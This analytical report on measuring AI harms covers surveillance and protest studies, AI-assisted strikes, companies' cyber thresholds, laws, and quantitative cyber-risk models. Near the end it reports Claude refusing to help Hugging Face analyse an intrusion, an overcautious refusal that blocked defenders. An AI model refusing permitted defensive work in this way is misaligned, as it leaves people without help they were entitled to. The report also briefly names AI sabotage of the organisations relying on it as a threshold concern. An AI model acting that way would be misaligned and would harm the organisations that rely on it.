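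Unlike the weather, the purchases are not effectively random, so an area that bought a lot of facial recognition may also have hired more police or become better at negotiating with protesters. The researchers allowed for some differences between areas, including wealth, but could not allow for all of them. The cameras might also have deterred people even without the AI. Because GDELT depends on news reports, a local government that became better at censorship would appear to have fewer protests.

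The study also found that AI companies benefited from winning these contracts. They went on to develop more software, for commercial customers as well as the government, and became more likely to export. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later paper by the same team, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. This extends the pattern beyond China, but it is not an independent replication and does not show what the importers did with the technology.

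Fewer protests could mean that police arrested the organisers or that people were afraid to go out. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, comes closer to measuring what happened to individuals. He compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security rose, while spending on public services fell. This is evidence that cheaper surveillance does more than save a state money. The systems mostly predate modern AI, so the study supports the general threat model but not any estimate of what language models add.

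### Self-censorship

Surveillance can silence people without arrests if they believe they are being watched. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views had climbed to about 3.0 million a month just before the revelations. They fell 27%, to 2.2 million, within two months and had not recovered a year later.

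Penney found no comparable fall in other groups of articles, so a general decline in Wikipedia's readership cannot explain the result. Some of the fall could be fading interest after the bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013, which probably sent many people to these pages. Wikipedia's figures do not identify readers, so Penney could not tell from them whether the people who stopped reading had heard of Snowden. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found a similar pattern on Google, where people searched less for terms they might not want the government to see.

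Newer experiments have tested whether people react differently when the watcher is an AI. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four studies with 1,195 participants. In two of them, people came up with ideas while either an algorithm or a person supposedly monitored them. Those who thought an algorithm was watching performed worse and criticised the monitoring more.

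The study gives some reason to think that AI monitoring would inhibit people more than human monitoring, but the setting resembled a workplace and nobody risked prison. Participants also complained more, which is the opposite of self-censorship, though people may be less willing to complain under a government that punishes critics.

A government that announces an AI able to read every message may frighten people into silence even if the system misses most dissidents. Researchers could test this by surveying people before and after their city announced such a system, and comparing them with people in cities with no such announcement. They would need a way to protect respondents, because people who censor themselves online may also give safe answers to a survey.

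### Civilian deaths in AI-assisted strikes

The main public datasets on deaths in war do not separate AI-assisted strikes from others. ACLED and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program record violent events around the world, while the monitoring group Airwars investigates reports of civilian harm from particular strikes. These groups can often establish where a strike happened, who was responsible and roughly how many people died. But they cannot learn from witnesses or satellite images which software proposed the target, and armies, which have that information, seldom publish it.

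Even a dataset that labelled every strike correctly could be misleading. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes with AI and 100 without:

| | Strikes in cities | Civilian deaths per city strike | Strikes in open country | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 80 | 2 | 20 | 160 |
| Without AI | 20 | 3 | 80 | 60 |

If no civilians die in the open country, the AI-assisted strikes kill more than twice as many people overall as those without AI, even though each city strike with AI is less deadly, because the army used AI mainly where civilians were most at risk. The totals would still matter if the AI had led the army to strike cities more often, so the dataset would also have to show how the number and location of strikes changed after the army adopted the system.

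Each entry would therefore need to record:

- what the AI did, such as proposing the target, ranking it or only choosing the aircraft
- the type of target, the weapon and the number of people nearby
- how long officers spent on the target and what evidence they saw
- how many civilians the army expected to kill, and how many an independent investigation found that it had killed

The army would also have to include the targets that officers rejected, because otherwise researchers could not tell how often human review prevented a mistake.

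Commanders do not choose at random when to use AI, so researchers would still need a fair comparison. A system's gradual introduction could provide one if some units received it months before others for reasons unrelated to the fighting, such as a training schedule. Researchers could then compare civilian deaths across the units before and after each received the system. Use of the Maven Smart System spread quickly during 2026, so the Pentagon may already have the records for such a study.

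## How precisely the risks have been defined and estimated

AI companies and lawmakers have to decide which models need safeguards without a full record of the harm AI has done. Most of them set thresholds of capability or potential harm at which a developer takes extra precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared twelve developers' policies and found capability thresholds in nine.

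### The companies' cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical", which requires safeguards during development as well, if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

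- find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems"
- devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, making it the first model to reach that level. In tests led by human experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

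OpenAI justifies the rating under the first condition, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems. The published evidence falls a little short, because OpenAI describes only one browser and one operating system in detail and does not specify how many would be enough. OpenAI cautiously chose the higher rating anyway, but a less cautious company could have used the same wording to justify a lower one. AISI's "Zero Energy" results three months later fit the second condition better, because the models received only an objective and the network was well secured, apart from the setup mistake.

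In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, two weeks before the rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to apply. It covers a model that gives attackers "sufficient uplift" in high-impact attacks to increase expected harm "at severe scale", as quoted in an industry body's report, Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether a model has crossed it without knowing what Google counts as sufficient, high-impact and severe. One of Meta's thresholds is much easier to test, since it requires a model to take over a fully updated corporate network on its own. "Zero Energy" came close to such a test, though its machines were not fully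 updated.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. Anthropic had earlier listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as a concern. It now covers hacking in a separate document, written to comply with California law, where it sorts models into capability tiers.

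The Frontier Model Forum found that most companies' thresholds apply when a model either helps people with little skill carry out sophisticated attacks or carries out whole attacks alone. The companies generally set no threshold for how much a model helps elite hackers, although those hackers may be able to do the most damage. The Russian espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in September involved that kind of help. The Forum also acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" uplift, so each developer has to use its own judgment.

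The companies also measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI tracks only dangers that nobody could bring about with the tools of 2021, while Amazon compares a model with whatever research and tools are publicly available at the time. A new model that can do no more than an open-weight model released last year could still count as dangerous under OpenAI's approach, because both models far exceed the tools of 2021. Under Amazon's approach, the new model would add no uplift, and the baseline rises every time someone releases a stronger open-weight model.

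### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic" risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For hacking to count, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

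That condition excludes most of the attacks described so far. The Binance theft cost more than six times the law's dollar threshold, but people directed it. In the Chinese campaign of 2025, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work while people approved the main steps, so a lawyer could argue that the supervision was meaningful. The cyber provision therefore fits scenarios where an agent breaks in without orders much better than those where criminals or spies use AI as a tool.

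The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, defines cyber risk more broadly. Its provision on "cyber offence" covers models that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making such attacks easier for people with less skill. The provision does not require the model to act alone, and it sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage.

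| | Harm it is meant to prevent | Does it cover hackers who use AI as a tool? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No cyber threshold |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Only if the model acts without meaningful supervision |
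| EU code | Large-scale effects, with no figure | Yes |

The law and the code both leave developers to set and explain their own thresholds for what a model must be able to do before it counts as dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the companies' voluntary frameworks were a foundation for these rules. A regulator can therefore more easily check that a company has followed its own threshold than show that the threshold is too high.

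### Why surveillance and conventional weapons have no threshold

None of these companies or sets of rules has a threshold for surveillance or ordinary military use. The closest is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which mentions weapons development as an example. But Anthropic says it will test only for automated AI research for now, because that is easier to assess and could speed up everything else.

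The companies give general reasons for keeping their lists short. Anthropic wants its policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and deals with other harms through its usage policy. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the path to harm is plausible, the capability can be measured, and the harm would be severe, new since 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list because persuasion did not meet the definition of severe harm, and because the company thought many of the solutions lay with society as a whole.

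OpenAI does not apply these criteria to surveillance, which would probably fail at least two of them. The criteria work well for disasters but badly for a gradual loss of liberty. In Xinjiang, officials sent more than 15,000 people to camps in a week after a computer flagged them. This was a terrible harm, but it required nothing like a frontier model, so it was not new in OpenAI's sense. It would also be hard to express in deaths or dollars.

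A capability threshold works poorly for surveillance. Summarising messages and matching names are ordinary skills, so any threshold low enough to cover them would cover nearly every useful model. The danger depends on who uses the model and whom they use it on. The EU accordingly restricts certain uses, such as live face recognition by police in public places, whatever the model's abilities.

This reason applies much less well to conventional weapons. Anthropic has measured how often software written by its models guides a simulated drone into a moving car, and a company could set a threshold for that rate. The cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but OpenAI's use of "many" is too.

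Legal exemptions also cover the most powerful users. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the US federal government, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That leaves usage policies and contracts to limit these uses, which is why Anthropic and the Pentagon fought hard over a few clauses.

Companies sometimes broaden their lists of risks when the law requires it. Harmful manipulation is one of the four main risks in the EU code. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, but a year later it included harmful manipulation in a separate document on its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2026).

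### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon has had an official definition of autonomous weapons since 2012. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines them as weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon can meet this definition even if a person can stop it.

The directive allows such weapons but requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining "appropriate". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive excludes hacking tools, so an AI agent that chose and attacked computer networks on its own would not need this review.

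Governments at the UN have debated autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing a treaty. The draft text negotiators were using in 2025 describes a weapon that can identify or select a target and attack it "without intervention by a human user" in those tasks, which is close to the Pentagon's definition. China has proposed a far narrower category of unacceptable weapons. A weapon falls into it only if it is lethal, fully independent of humans, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in effect and able to evolve by learning. Few armies would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, so a country could ban everything in that category and still build almost any drone it wanted.

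| System | Autonomous under the Pentagon's definition? | Unacceptable under China's? |
|---|---|---|
| Maven proposes a building and an officer approves the strike | No | No |
| A Ukrainian pilot locks a drone on to a target, and software finishes the flight | No | No |
| A drone searches an area and attacks whatever it identifies as a tank, but its operator can recall it | Yes | No |

All these definitions exclude software that only recommends targets, however briefly an officer looks at each one.

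### Nine numerical models of cybercrime

A company can use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to estimate how much harm to expect or how much of it the safeguards would prevent. Murray and colleagues made the most precise attempt to estimate both in a set of cyber risk models published in December 2025. They explain the general approach in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), and compare it with aviation, where the US regulator requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

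The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main kinds of attack.
2. Break each one into the four factors introduced earlier: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose measurements of AI ability, such as test scores, that might indicate how the factors will change.
5. Ask experts how much a model with a given score would change each factor.
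6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

Murray and colleagues chose nine scenarios, graded by the attackers' ability from 1 (hobbyists) to 5 (the best-equipped states):

| Attackers' level | Attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tricking companies with fraudulent messages |
| 2 | Buying stolen passwords, then stealing data for extortion |
| 2 | Breaking into companies and selling the access |
| 3 | Flooding a company's systems to knock them offline |
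| 3 | Ransomware against small companies |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site |
| 5 | Espionage |

Two attacks appear at two sizes to test whether AI helps the same attackers to reach bigger targets.

For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts each estimated the factors on their own, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They gave both a best guess and a range. For example, an expert might put the chance of success at 15% but consider anything from 8% to 25% plausible. The simulation draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible losses, which can support a claim such as "there is a 10% chance that damage will exceed $1 billion".

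Language models acting as experts supplied most of the estimates, and a human expert checked them for implausible values. In the scenario that people also estimated, the models gave similar probabilities but often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. The models' estimates also expressed less uncertainty than people's.

The main results are comparisons. AI available at the time increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and AI that could reliably pass all the tests increased it much further. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. All four factors contributed to the increase, and no single one explained it across the scenarios. Of the 14 stages of an attack, AI helped most with getting into the target's systems, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

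The result of seven out of nine is less striking than it sounds, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they already expected AI to help. They also assumed that every attacker uses AI fully and that safeguards do not hinder them. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. So far, the models are useful because they let critics identify which number is wrong instead of arguing about whether the danger is "significant".

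### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 criminals each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected loss is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $50 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 15%, the expected loss becomes 100 × 20 × 0.15 × $1 million, or $300 million a year.

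The higher success rate alone would raise the loss to $150 million, while doubling the attempts alone would raise it to $100 million. But the least certain input may matter more than the one that changed most. A success rate anywhere from 10% to 20% would put the loss between $200 million and $400 million. If AI might also attract newcomers, and the number of criminals could be anywhere from 50 to 1,000, the loss would be between $150 million and $3 billion even with the success rate fixed at 15%.

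The real experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, than about probabilities. This fits the difference in range, since a success rate cannot exceed 100% and the quantities have no such limit.

Test scores help little in estimating the most uncertain inputs. Murray and colleagues used two tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 flaws in real software. Neither measures how many people will turn to crime. The researchers had no suitable test of AI's ability to deceive people, so even their estimates for fraudulent messages relied on tests of technical skill.

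Benchmark scores are only loosely connected even to attackers' success rate. Early 2025 models scored about 20% on Cybench and a later Claude model scored 60%, but that does not mean that attackers succeed three times as often. In the invented example, two experts might see the same score, and one might estimate that the new model raises the success rate from 5% to 8%, while the other estimates 20%. With twice as many attempts, the first expert would predict a loss of $160 million and the second $400 million.

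A risk model based on a test that has become too easy produces the same risk estimate for every AI model that gets full marks. It would need harder tests and new expert estimates to distinguish between them.

An expected loss also does not show how the damage is distributed. The 300 successful attacks in the example might cost $1 million each, or 299 of them might cost $100,000 each and the last one about $270 million. The average is the same, but only the $270 million loss might ruin a company or close a group of hospitals. The simulation can show this difference only if the experts have put realistic odds on a very large loss, and they have few past cases to guide them.

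### Which other risks could be counted

AI-generated target lists would be the easiest military scenario to model in this way. An analyst could estimate deaths from mistaken strikes by multiplying the number of proposed targets, the share that are wrong, the share of wrong targets that officers approve and the average number of people killed in each mistaken strike. An army using such a system could measure all four, but armies rarely publish the records.

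Some of the harm from surveillance can be counted. In the earlier example of a city of a million people, a 99% accurate system flagged 9,999 innocent residents. If police act on 1% of those flags, they wrong about 100 people, and if they act on half, they wrong about 5,000. The outcome depends mostly on what the police choose to do, which a single order from a minister can change overnight. One government's decisions don't average out the way the individual decisions of thousands of criminals tend to.

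The harm is also hard to add up. Researchers can count arrests and refused visas, but they have no agreed way to compare a month in detention with 10,000 people who stop discussing politics. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that develop through a chain of effects over time. Their example is disruption to the job market, but self-censorship seems to fit the description too.

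Nuclear escalation is the hardest of these risks to estimate from past events, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the yearly risk had been constant, 81 years without an attack would be compatible with any yearly risk up to about 3.6%. That range is very wide, and it doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk.

Breaking a risk into steps does not help much in estimating it when the probability of each step is a guess. Suppose a model has four steps, such as a false warning and a leader who believes it, and experts put the chance of each somewhere between 1% and 10%. Multiplying these gives a chance of all four between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. The steps are also not independent, since a crisis that makes a false warning more likely also makes leaders more likely to believe it. A diagram of the steps could still help people find places to add a check,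 even without probabilities.

### How much proof to require

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for doubting inflated claims about AI, want evidence of marginal harm before governments impose burdensome restrictions. Their best argument is that restrictions can also cause harm. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) warns that limiting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen defences that work whatever tools attackers use. A clinic that installs security fixes promptly is safer from criminals whether or not they use AI. Safeguards can also block defenders, as Hugging Face found when Claude would not help it analyse an intrusion.

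This position is compatible with thinking that AI is powerful. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, describes AI as transformative. They expect it to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive more slowly than its abilities because people and organisations take time to change. They argue for reforming institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

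Attackers may adapt faster than the organisations they attack. Criminals don't need a procurement process or staff training, and the group that attacked firewalls through the PHP flaws was using its own exploit within about three days of the fix. Militaries can also move quickly, as the number of Maven users doubled in about eight months. But the mass exploitation that many people feared from the PHP flaws had not appeared by the end of October, which suggests that attackers also face practical obstacles.

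In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against waiting for proof of harm before regulating AI. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence. Waiting is also a policy choice, and the public suffers if the danger turns out to be real. Evidence is scarce partly because policy allows AI companies, which hold most of the relevant records, to keep them private. They therefore want early rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and access for independent assessors.

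If nobody had to show that a disaster was likely, almost any imagined one could justify a restriction. This is a strong objection to banning open-weight models on the basis of a scenario, but a weak one to a duty to report incidents, which is easy to repeal and much less burdensome. Kapoor and Narayanan also favour greater transparency, so the two sides disagree most about restrictions that are burdensome or hard to reverse.

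The invented example shows why that disagreement is hard to settle. Suppose a rule would cost $100 million a year and prevent half of the harm that AI adds. If AI raises the success rate to 15%, it adds $250 million in losses, and the rule prevents $125 million, more than it costs. If AI raises the rate only to 8%, it adds $110 million, and the rule prevents $55 million, less than it costs. Both sides could accept the same test scores and arithmetic and still disagree about the rule because they expect different success rates.

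More evidence should narrow that gap for cyberattacks, because victims, insurers and security firms all see part of what happens. For surveillance and targeting, the government agency that uses the system often holds nearly all the evidence and can classify it. If critics must prove harm before any limit applies, they may never be able to, even if the harm is great. A more reasonable rule would require the agency to show independent inspectors its error rates and approval records before it expands the system.
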